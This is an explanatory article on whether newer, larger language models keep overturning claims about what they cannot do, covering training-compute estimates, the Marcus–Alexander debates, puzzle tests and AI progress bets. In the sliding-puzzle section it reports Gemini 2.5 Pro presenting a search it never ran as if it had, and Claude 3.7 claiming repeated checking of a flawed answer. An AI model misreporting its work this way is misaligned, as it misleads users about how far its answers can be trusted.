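# Do larger language models keep refuting claims about what language models cannot do?

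## What is scaled, and what "cannot" can mean

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) made the approach famous, and their successors now answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Since 2020, critics have tested new models on questions that look easy, collected the ones the models got wrong, and argued from these errors that models of this kind have a lasting limit. Later models then answered many of those questions correctly. People who follow the field disagree about how much this history tells us about the next claimed limit, partly because they use words differently. "Larger" can refer to several quantities, which have grown at different rates, and "cannot" can mean anything from "failed on one occasion" to "will never succeed, whatever engineers do with text".

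### What developers scale

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given some text, it uses adjustable numbers called parameters to compute a probability for each token that might come next. GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has about 175 billion. The training data are the texts the model learns from, which for GPT-3 came mostly from the internet. At each step of training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations) and compare models by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

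Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text. It rewards only likely continuations, so a purely pretrained model asked where someone's clothes are may well continue with a second question, because questions on web pages often come in lists. Post-training is the later training on instructions, on human or AI feedback, and on problems whose answers a program can check. Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer after training. A model can use more of it by making several attempts or by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written before the answer.

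It is not obvious why guessing tokens should teach a network anything about clothes. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by Gwern Branwen prompted by GPT-3, offers an explanation using arithmetic. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space a general procedure for addition would need, so early in training it memorises. But it cannot store every sum in an internet-sized collection of text, so with enough examples, the most efficient way to predict the sums is to do the addition. By the same reasoning, a network that has to predict enough stories about errands would do best by keeping track of where things are, including clothes. Gwern presented the explanation as a suggestion about a question that researchers still heavily debated.

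### How far apart the generations are

The figures below come from a public database of training compute kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Orders of magnitude above GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | estimate | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | published by OpenAI | 2.2 |
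| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | estimate | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ (or 6.4 × 10²⁵) | estimate | 5.0 (or 4.5) |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | estimate | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | estimate | 3.9 |

Only the GPT-3 figure comes from the developer's own count. Gwern gives it as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.1 × 10²³ operations, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Epoch AI estimated the GPT-4 figure from the probable hardware and length of the training run. It expects figures it labels "confident" to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30.

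GPT-4.5's training compute is especially uncertain. Two of Epoch AI's lists differ on it more than threefold. Epoch has also estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days, which makes the highest implied compute 4.6 times the lowest. The Decoder reported that Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said the model lay at the "next order of magnitude". That seems to favour the higher figure, but he was counting efficiency gains as well as raw computing power, so the remark is weak evidence. Epoch inferred the lower figure from the model's benchmark scores, so it can't be used to test whether more compute improved those scores.

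Training compute grew by a factor of about 160 from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about 70 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which are very large increases even allowing for wide error in the estimates. GPT-5 then used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained a better model with less compute by focusing on post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques for training "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought, then let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch calls this tenfold reduction a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

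The industry-wide trend looks smoother. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But when Epoch AI was already publishing data from July 2026, the largest training run it knew of was still Grok 4's, and the biggest runs have not always produced the best models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes post-training, as the pseudonymous forum writer backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Still, some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 apparently used less than half the compute in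 Epoch AI's higher figure for GPT-4.5. It is fair to say that larger models kept refuting the critics from 2020 to 2023, but for the years since, it is safer to say that newer models did.

### Three claims about one question

Suppose a user tells a language model that they left some clothes at the dry cleaner's yesterday and have not collected them, then asks where the clothes are. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, asked the early GPT models questions like this. If the model replies that the clothes are in the wardrobe, a critic might draw any of three conclusions.

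The mildest claim is that today's model cannot answer the question. One wrong reply is weak evidence even for that. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the next attempt may be right. Rewording the request may also produce a right answer, and Gwern thought that bad prompts had lowered GPT-3's published benchmark scores. To refute the claim, someone has to get the right answer from the same model reliably, even when the details change, for example to shoes at the cobbler's or clothes that a sister has since picked up. Changing the details guards against contamination, the chance that the original question was in the training data and the model is repeating the answer. A later model's success makes the claim out of date but does not refute it.

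A critic who goes further claims that no larger model built by the same method will answer the question. The test is to hold the method fixed, increase the parameters, data and compute, and see whether reliable answers appear. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, described a demanding version. He imagined a GPT-10 that was like GPT-3 with "no extra bells and whistles, just bigger", and promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if it could take in whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters. The condition about bells and whistles matters because if the larger model has also trained on problems with checkable answers, or writes a chain of thought, or calls a search engine, its success may come from the addition and not from the size. GPT-4 is already an impure test by this standard, since OpenAI had trained it on images and given it a good deal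 of post-training.

A model's failure is much weaker evidence for the claim about size than a success is against it, because a larger model might still succeed. So a critic who wants to establish the claim needs a mathematical proof, a score that stays flat over several orders of magnitude of model size, or some other evidence beyond a list of errors.

The boldest version of the claim is that no neural network that learns from text alone will ever answer the question. Any network that learned only from text would refute it by answering reliably, whatever its size or design, however much post-training it has had and however long it reasons. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 as models of images as well as language, so a right answer from any of them would not strictly refute the claim. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025 that Epoch AI lists under language only, would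 be a cleaner test.

If DeepSeek-R1 reliably says that the clothes are at the dry cleaner's, the claim about text is false. That would not refute the claim about size, because R1's developers built it by a different method and with less training compute than GPT-4. Epoch puts R1's training compute at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4's.

A critic may also grant that a model answers correctly but say that it has no model of the world, only something like a giant lookup table. This claim is easy to confuse with the others, but it concerns how the system arrives at its answers, so correct answers about dry cleaning cannot refute it. Success on variations that nobody has written down would count against a lookup table, and so would evidence from inside the network.

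### Who holds what

Much of the argument took shape in 2022, in an exchange of essays between Marcus and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander expected particular errors to disappear in later versions, but he was unsure whether scaling alone would be enough. Readers often miss that uncertainty. He called himself "close to 50-50" on whether a large enough network would develop the deeper abilities without anyone designing them in, and he gave only a 40% chance that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with human-level ability across all kinds of tasks) would arrive without any further paradigm shift. He mainly objected to inferring from a model's errors that it lacks a faculty. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child lacked a model of the world too. The comparison shows that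 a middling score alone is poor evidence that a faculty is absent, though one child and a short list of questions cannot show that the child and GPT-3 make mistakes for the same reason.

Gwern went further. He states the scaling hypothesis as the claim that intelligence is simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a scale that was then out of reach. He had expected returns to start falling off by about 100 billion parameters, and he took GPT-3 as evidence that they had not. But he did not expect text and size alone to be enough. He answered his own question about whether GPT was part of the route to AGI with "Not the whole picture, but a big part", and he considered GPT-3's design obsolete and its web-text training data impoverished.

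Marcus and Davis hold that as models get larger, individual errors disappear but the underlying fault remains. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly. But he saw no reason to think that the real problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away, and he predicted that he and Davis would find plenty of new failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Marcus also objected to the suggestion that he had claimed a proof. He saw the failures as evidence that the field should consider alternatives, and he put the probability that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%.

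Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, attributes the limit to training on text, which he argues leaves out most of what people and animals learn about the physical world by watching it and acting in it. Marcus, who has often clashed with him, reported that they completely agreed that scale alone was unlikely to be enough. The dry-cleaner question is a weak test of LeCun's view because people often write about errands. Tasks that nobody bothers to describe would test it better.

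François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to resist memorisation, holds that the limits of pretraining were real. He says that enlarging pretrained models barely helped with unfamiliar puzzles, and that progress came when developers added methods that let a model search and reason while it answers. On this account, the critics were right about pretraining, and the later successes came from a different method.

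Much of the disagreement is now about how different a system must be to count as a new method. In 2022 Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if a language model became one component of a larger system that could read and write a memory of symbolic statements. Alexander was willing to allow sensors, actuators and longer inputs without calling it a shift. The reasoning models that arrived two years later fit neither description well. They are the same kind of network, with no symbolic database attached, but they depend on a kind of post-training that GPT-3 never had and on far more computation per answer. People who consider this the same method will say that the claim about size has been refuted on many tasks, while those who consider it a new method can say that the same results leave the claim untested.

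## Failed prompts tried again on later models

In January 2020, Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay about everyday sentences that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. He took the errors as evidence against the empiricist idea that a learner with nothing built in can come to understand the world from enough experience. GPT-3 appeared a few months later and did better on many of the same problems. That August, Marcus and Davis called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit" in an *MIT Technology Review* article that presented a second set of failures.

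Alexander put a selection from both lists to a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022. He had just agreed to a bet about image generators, and in *My Bet* he offered the lists as his reason for expecting such errors to go away. He typed in the original prompts word for word. These are some of the results, with the prompts shortened:

| Prompt | Older model's continuation | Newer GPT-3, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
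| "I put two trophies on a table, and then add another"; the total is … | GPT-2: "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that'" | "three" |
| Someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home; the keys are now … | GPT-2: "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere" | "in my purse" |
| Someone who grew up in Mykonos speaks fluent … | GPT-2: "Creole" | "Greek" |
| Clothes are at the dry cleaner's, not yet collected; where are they? | GPT-3 (2020): "I have a lot of clothes" | "Your clothes are at the dry cleaner's" |
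| A thirsty person with a cold adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice | GPT-3 (2020): the person drinks it and is "now dead" | The person takes a sip to check the taste |
| A dining table is too wide for the doorway | GPT-3 (2020): saw the door in half | "remove the legs of the table" |

Alexander judged that the newer GPT-3 correctly answered between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were marked, and 4.5 of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He gave the half mark for a story about a lawyer with a stained suit and a stylish bathing suit. In the original model's continuation, the lawyer wore the bathing suit to court. The newer model's continuation had the lawyer do the same, but added that this was not normal court attire and began drafting an excuse.

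Alexander thought some of the wrong answers were reasonable. The model completed a sentence about growing up in Trenton, New Jersey, and speaking a language fluently with "Spanish". He pointed out that Americans seldom tell each other, in English, that they are fluent in English, and when he asked for the person's first language instead, the model answered correctly. The prompt about the keys needed more rewording. In one version the model's answer was that they were "gone" by morning, and it placed them on the table in the bar only when the prompt was in question-and-answer form. These trials show that the model could produce the right answers and that some of Marcus's prompts were unclear. But testers will overstate a model's reliability if they reword only the prompts that got wrong answers and stop when a right one appears, and critics will understate it if they keep trying prompts until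 one fails.

Alexander attributed the improvement to "AI size" in the full title of his essay, and he described the newer model as bigger. Marcus and Davis identified it as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on instructions and human ratings. If they were right, the better answers came at least partly from that training, and the rerun is poor evidence about size.

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, one of Alexander's readers gave it all fifteen prompts, and it answered every one correctly. The reader had first asked for short answers, which helped somewhat because it made clear that GPT-4 should answer the questions rather than continue a story.

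By then the prompts were well known, and people suspected contamination. In 2022 Marcus had already relayed a suggestion that OpenAI might have added his examples to its training data, which outsiders could not inspect. Alexander had tried a similar example alongside each prompt and found no sign of this. The reader who tested GPT-4 reworded a couple of the prompts and got equally good answers. Someone else in that discussion pointed out that most web pages quoting Marcus's prompts also quote GPT-3's wrong continuations, so a model that copied its training data would tend to repeat the mistakes. That is a good argument against accidental copying, but it doesn't rule out deliberate training on similar questions, and a couple of rewordings is a very small sample.

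### Backsliding and "general phenomena"

Marcus replied to Alexander the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, granting that particular examples had improved. But he passed on Davis's objection that Alexander had "only tested examples that the old version got wrong" and so could not have noticed any backsliding. A new model might lose as many right answers as it gains and still look better on a list of old failures.

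Davis had retried the full set of *Technology Review* questions on InstructGPT. He found fewer outlandish answers and some corrections, but the newer model also got some questions wrong that the older one had got right. Marcus called the overall difference "far more modest" than one might have expected and suggested that Alexander's good result on six questions was a fluke. He gave no counts, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. Davis's objection applies equally to GPT-4's perfect score, since all fifteen prompts were old failures. The score is therefore limited evidence of general improvement, but it still counts against the claim that models can't answer those fifteen prompts.

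Marcus also explained why the lists were so short. He and Davis had asked OpenAI for access to GPT-3 in 2020. Greg Brockman, then the company's chief technology officer, promised them an invitation with special priority, but it never came, and OpenAI didn't open GPT-3 to the public until November 2021. They tested the model through an account that someone on Twitter let them use, and published all of the roughly 150 examples they tried. With so little access, Marcus wrote, they could develop "a pretty good hunch" at best, and couldn't be sure that any single example was solid. That is a fair excuse for the examples that later models got right, but it also means that the evidence for a lasting limit was weak from the start.

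Davis's main answer was that the question was about "the replicability of the general phenomena", not about what happened to particular strings of words. He named six classes of problem in which he thought models still failed: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and individuals, and non sequiturs. People had recently discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, which makes a model write out a chain of thought, raised GPT-3's scores on some reasoning problems. For a new example in biology, Davis added the phrase to a prompt that asked when a cow that had died the day before would be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned that a new cow would have to be born, and concluded that the answer was nine months.

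Marcus was right that a limit claim should be about a class of problems rather than a single example, such as the one about the dry cleaner. But testing such a claim requires knowing how often a model must fail for the phenomenon to count as still present, and he did not say. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. A determined tester could find plenty of failures in a model that gets one question in three wrong, or even one in a hundred, so Marcus's prediction could come true even if the model had become far more reliable.

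Alexander's five-year-old did only slightly better than GPT-3 on these questions. The child got 11 right and GPT-3 got 9.5, if both scores are out of the fifteen prompts. But Marcus and Davis had picked the prompts because earlier models failed them, so the scores don't show how GPT-3 compares with children on ordinary questions.

Some people who discussed the GPT-4 result argued that if a class of problems really does stay hard, someone should be able to write a benchmark of such problems that each new model keeps failing. Others defended the critics' habit of changing examples. They argued that people's flexible intelligence has no exact definition, so when someone suggests that a model has it, testers can only look for important abilities the model still lacks. In their view, changing examples is fair as long as the new one tests something that matters.

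Marcus's next example was the word "third". He agreed in 2023 that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 but asked how anyone could make a system safe if it did not understand that word after so much training. When another user tested GPT-4, it correctly found the third item in a list and the third word in a sentence. Asked for the third letter of the third word, it picked the wrong word, which the user did not notice at first. Questions about letters are a poor test of whether a model understands numbers, because a model receives text as tokens rather than as individual letters.

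When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Marcus spent about an hour with it. It got several of his first questions right, and OpenAI had already fixed an early problem with counting the letter r in "blueberries". The model "only fell apart altogether" when he turned to images. The test was informal, but Marcus is practiced at breaking these systems, and in 2020 a few lines about juice or laundry had been enough to make a model fail. In 2025 he said his main position in 2022 had been that more training data alone would not cure faulty reasoning and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and that this still seemed true.

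### An object on a pushed table

LeCun used his best-known example to make a broader claim than Marcus made with any of his prompts. In a 2022 podcast interview, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, even if as powerful as a "GPT 5000".

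GPT-4 could answer the question about a year later. That success doesn't clearly show that a model can learn the answer from text alone, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on images, and transcripts of the interview had put both the question and its answer into writing. But LeCun's premise already had a weakness. People rarely write that objects move with the table they stand on, though they often write sentences that depend on this fact, such as ones about waiters carrying trays or coffee spilling when somebody bumps a desk. By Gwern's argument about prediction, a network could learn the fact from those sentences.

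LeCun has since supported the argument with numbers. According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he calculates that a person would need half a million years to read the text that a modern language model learns from, while a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes in some 16,000 waking hours. He concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. This conclusion is about the overall level a system can reach, so correct answers to particular questions about the physical world, such as one about a table, could not refute it, however many there were.

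### Krishnan's exact puzzles

Once the everyday questions had become too easy, critics turned to other problems, as two later lists show. The essayist Rohit Krishnan began *What can LLMs never do?* (2024) by conceding that models had passed nearly every test people had set them. He then described small, exact puzzles that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus could not solve, among them sudoku, the word game Wordle, and grids of letters that must form words in both directions. He also cited the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned from its training data that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space may fail to name her when asked who the first woman in space was.

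Krishnan spent two weeks on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. He could not train a network to predict the next grid, even on an 8-by-8 board. A GPT model learned some simpler games of this kind on a row of 32 cells but failed on rows of 64 or 96, so it had apparently not learned the underlying rule. He blamed what he called goal drift, in which a model loses track of what it should attend to over many dependent steps because it writes one token at a time and cannot go back to fix an earlier one.

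He was less categorical than his title. He thought that memory, tools and repeated checking might produce results as good as general reasoning in the areas people care about, and that a model that could write a program to play the Game of Life would not need to play it unaided. He also told a cautionary story about the software engineer Victor Taelin, who announced that "GPTs will NEVER solve the A::B problem", a puzzle about rewriting strings of symbols. Taelin offered $10,000 to anyone who proved him wrong, and someone claimed the money within a day.

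Krishnan's difficulty with the Game of Life was not a limit of the transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models. One of his readers pointed to a very small transformer, published three months after the essay, that had learned the game. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) describes two later systems. LifeGPT, trained on 10,000 random boards, predicted the next state perfectly for 109 of 110 new ones. AutomataGPT, trained on 100 different rules, was 98.5% accurate over one step on rules that were not in its training data. Learning from very few examples is harder. In the same paper, a transformer trained on ten boards, with shifted, rotated and mirrored copies, predicted the next state perfectly for about 81% of new boards, but for only 69% of boards with fewer adjacent live squares than any in its training data. That drop resembles the one Krishnan saw when he lengthened the row.

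General-purpose models have a more mixed record. Ten months after the essay, a reader reported that DeepSeek-R1 could play the Game of Life in an ordinary chat. *VDAWorld* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3.0 on six starting positions, each given as a picture with a caption. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions scored 0.83 after one step and 0.74 after nine. Gemini handled the simpler positions but could not make out the difficult ones, so some of its errors came from reading the picture rather than applying the rule.

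The blog post *Sudoku Night* (2025) reports an informal test from December 2025 in which only 7 of 79 models solved an easy *New York Times* sudoku without running code. The blogger's wife solved it in 59 seconds. One puzzle is a small sample, and the proportion depends heavily on which models the blogger chose. The seven successes are more informative, since they show that some models could solve such a puzzle without tools by the end of 2025. A reader of Krishnan's essay tried Wordle on DeepSeek with two words. It found "color" in three guesses but failed on "vivid" because it wrongly ruled out D as the last letter.

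*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports a larger experiment that comes closer to testing goal drift. Models had to work out the state of a game after five moves, with the wording disguised so that they could not rely on recognising the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the state exactly right 85% of the time in checkers but only 10% of the time in chess. Its chess positions were nearly right, with an average overlap with the true position of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, got no position exactly right in either game. Small errors over several steps were thus still common in a strong model of 2025, as Krishnan's account would predict, but their frequency varied greatly with the model and the game.

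### Sotala's surprises

In April 2025 the writer Kaj Sotala published *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. He wrote that later successes on the tasks in it "will not update my position at all", because developers could easily train a model to do any of them. He found it telling that models with so much training had not already learned to do them, and he inferred that such models could not cope with real novelty.

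His most precise example was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three gaps on a three-by-three board. He asked for the smallest number of moves between two arrangements. In Claude 3.7's answer, pieces vanished and reappeared, despite a claim that the work had been checked several times. The answers from DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's o3-mini all included a diagonal move, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution, described as "carefully reasoned and optimized". The right answer is 15. Each move shifts one piece by one square, and the six pieces must travel at least 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares, so no solution can be shorter, and a solution of that length exists.

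Other items were less exact. Models kept asking several questions at once after Sotala told them to ask one, and OpenAI's o1 repeatedly lost at tic-tac-toe in the same way. In a story he was writing with Claude, a character touched an object in her jacket pocket after leaving the jacket in a closet. In another, Claude had federal agents with full legal powers pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital. Sotala thought that made no sense, but a reader replied that law enforcement officers do sometimes pose as members of other agencies.

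Readers began retesting at once. Both o1 and its successor o3 solved the sliding puzzle by writing and running a search program. OpenAI released o4-mini within days of the post. It gave the answer 15 and a valid list of moves, probably also by running a program, but missed the simple proof that 15 is the minimum. Sotala accepted any method that gave the right result. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same search but did not run it, and reported 23 moves as if it had.

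The claim that language models cannot solve sliding puzzles was false for the models of 2025 when they could write and run code, but close to true when they could not. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models without tools on the 8-puzzle, which has eight tiles and one gap. In one condition, each model received a list of all legal moves at every turn and only had to choose the best one. None of them solved a puzzle. They went in loops or made moves that brought them no closer to the goal.

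Models improved more clearly at noughts and crosses. In August 2025 a reader found that GPT-5 still fell into the familiar trap, but that the version that reasons before answering blocked it and won. At chess, newer models did worse. One reader got 24 fairly good moves out of GPT-4o before it lost track of the board, whereas the newer o4-mini blundered into checkmate within six moves and o3 within sixteen. These were single games, but Davis had said that a list of old failures would miss this kind of decline.

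Sotala soon found a new example himself when he asked Claude Opus 4 to check whether a coach's messages kept to a maximum of ten sentences. It repeatedly reported that messages of fewer than ten sentences broke the limit. This fits his prediction that models would keep failing at odd things nobody had trained them on. His position can be tested even if success or failure on particular tasks doesn't count against it, because he said he would change his mind if larger models returned to the earlier rate of improvement in generalising. He was at first about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, but he lowered that to at most 30% after discussing with readers how a model might learn to check its own work.

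Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Krishnan's or Sotala's list on the leading models of 2026. Apart from the small networks built for the Game of Life, the tests above used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show which items a current model would fail. Newer lists of limits tend to name broad weaknesses and contain few fixed questions to retest. The July 2026 forum post *current limitations of llms*, for example, includes reliability, poor judgment, spatial reasoning and handling very long texts.

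## Bets and dated predictions

People who test a model after its release can choose which prompts to try, when to reword them and when to stop. A bet greatly limits these choices, because the two sides agree on the test, the deadline and usually the judge before either knows the result. The odds also show roughly how confident each side is. Someone who stakes $300 to win $100 should expect to lose money unless their chance of winning is at least 75%. But a bet settles only what its terms cover, and people who bet on AI tend to choose tests that are easy to mark.

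### Five pictures in three years

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things a user asked for but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the ability it lacked compositionality, which means building or understanding a whole from its parts and their relations. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of these errors. Vitor, a reader of his blog, thought DALL-E 2 made them because it had no internal model of the world. Vitor considered a true solution "AI-complete", or as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet on it.

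Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander's account on his blog, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator of Alexander's choosing would draw ten images for each of five scenes:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
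- a 3D astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if at least three of the scenes had one image with every detail right. The loser would pay $100, and Gwern would judge if the bettors disagreed. This is a lenient test of reliability, because a model that drew a scene correctly only 7% of the time would still have about an even chance of getting it right at least once in ten images.

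| Date | Best model tested | Score | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3/5, cut to 1/5 | Alexander, then Edwin Chen's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2/5 | Chen's team |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3/5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5/5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

The September 2022 score depended on the judge. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander credited Imagen with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not generate people, so he had used robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. His readers objected. Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, then asked ten of its raters to mark the pictures. They clearly accepted only the cat. They split five to five on whether the llama had a bell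 on its tail, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer.

Surge AI also had twenty raters compare the two models' pictures without knowing which model had made each one. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, a much smaller difference than in Alexander's scores of 3 and 0. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. Prediction market users were also too optimistic, having given a 62% chance that Chen would declare the bet won by the end of 2023.

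GPT-4o then drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt, far more than the bet required. Gwern was sympathetic to Alexander's side of the wider argument, but both Vitor and Marcus accepted his verdict. The result is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the terms allowed any image generator, however its developers had built it. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o could follow any description. Alexander asked it for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key, and it got some of the details wrong. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction heard once. He admitted that he couldn't prove it and that, unlike the person, the model has access to the prompt the whole time.

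Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet but not that image generators had mastered compositionality. He had thought it "a stupid bet" from the start, because developers can train a model on extra examples of any known problem without solving the general problem, and these prompts had been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus found half a dozen failures in less than an hour.

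His examples show that GPT-4o still failed on odd combinations of parts. They are weaker evidence that it had merely memorised the five scenes, because he also reported that it correctly drew a new scene about as complicated as those in the bet. In that scene, a scientist in a nightclub held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. Alexander replied similarly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of roughly the same difficulty.

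Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He blamed them on "limitations inherent in LLMs" and asked Alexander whether he wanted another bet. He did not define "easy", but one test, based on his own search, would be to give him an hour with the best image generator of December 2027 and see whether he finds six failures that a teenager would notice. If he did, his forecast would be right, but his explanation would need separate evidence, since a model can also fail because it is too small or poorly trained.

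Vitor paid less attention to the pictures than to Alexander's conduct. He complained that Alexander had changed the terms to suit the models' restrictions, then declared victory, retracted it and declared it again, all without consulting him. Alexander agreed that he had behaved badly and apologised. Alexander's earlier account said they had both agreed to the robots, so it isn't clear how much say Vitor had. The best image generators could draw people by January 2024, so the robots probably didn't affect the final result.

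### Seven milestones, two early concessions

Also in 2022, a forum post argued that there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who thought this was strongly overstated, responded with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven milestones and predicted that AI would reach at most one of them. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and 3:1 odds in their own favour for 2030.

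Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the later one. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the second bet to break even, so they could take it without expecting to win. Barnett said he would probably lose it.

| Milestone | Standing at the 2026 deadline | Barnett's view in hindsight |
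|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Reached | Guessing alone scores 25% |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ FLOP, or on hardware costing $1 billion to rent | Unclear | The existing trend led there |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Reached | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems, first try | Reached | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
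| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Reached in 2025 | Perhaps easier than experts had said |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at human speed | Not reached | Still thought he was right |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not reached | 100,000 miles is not very far |

The standings of the three benchmarks and the robot come from a reader's count made about three years after the offer. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) recalls that internal models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved the equivalent of a gold-medal score on the olympiad in 2025. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet against Michael Vassar, and the 2025 result also appears to favour its writer. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* reports that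 Elon Musk seemed to admit in November 2025 that Tesla had not yet solved unsupervised driving. The compute milestone is hard to settle. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took only a two-thousandth of 10³⁰ FLOP, so a training run could have qualified only by its cost.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, long before either deadline. Barnett had started to doubt his side in 2022, when a new model did much better on MATH. He then downloaded the problems and found many that needed only a formula and some arithmetic. He also learned that the earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the test look hard, came from a version of GPT-2. He concluded that the test was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

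In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that he had also expected AGI too late, and that if he had extrapolated past trends, he would have seen that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. He moved his median date for AI that would "radically transform the human condition" from about 2070 to 2047. He still expected a long delay between high scores and large effects on the world, which is consistent with AI not having reached the two physical milestones.

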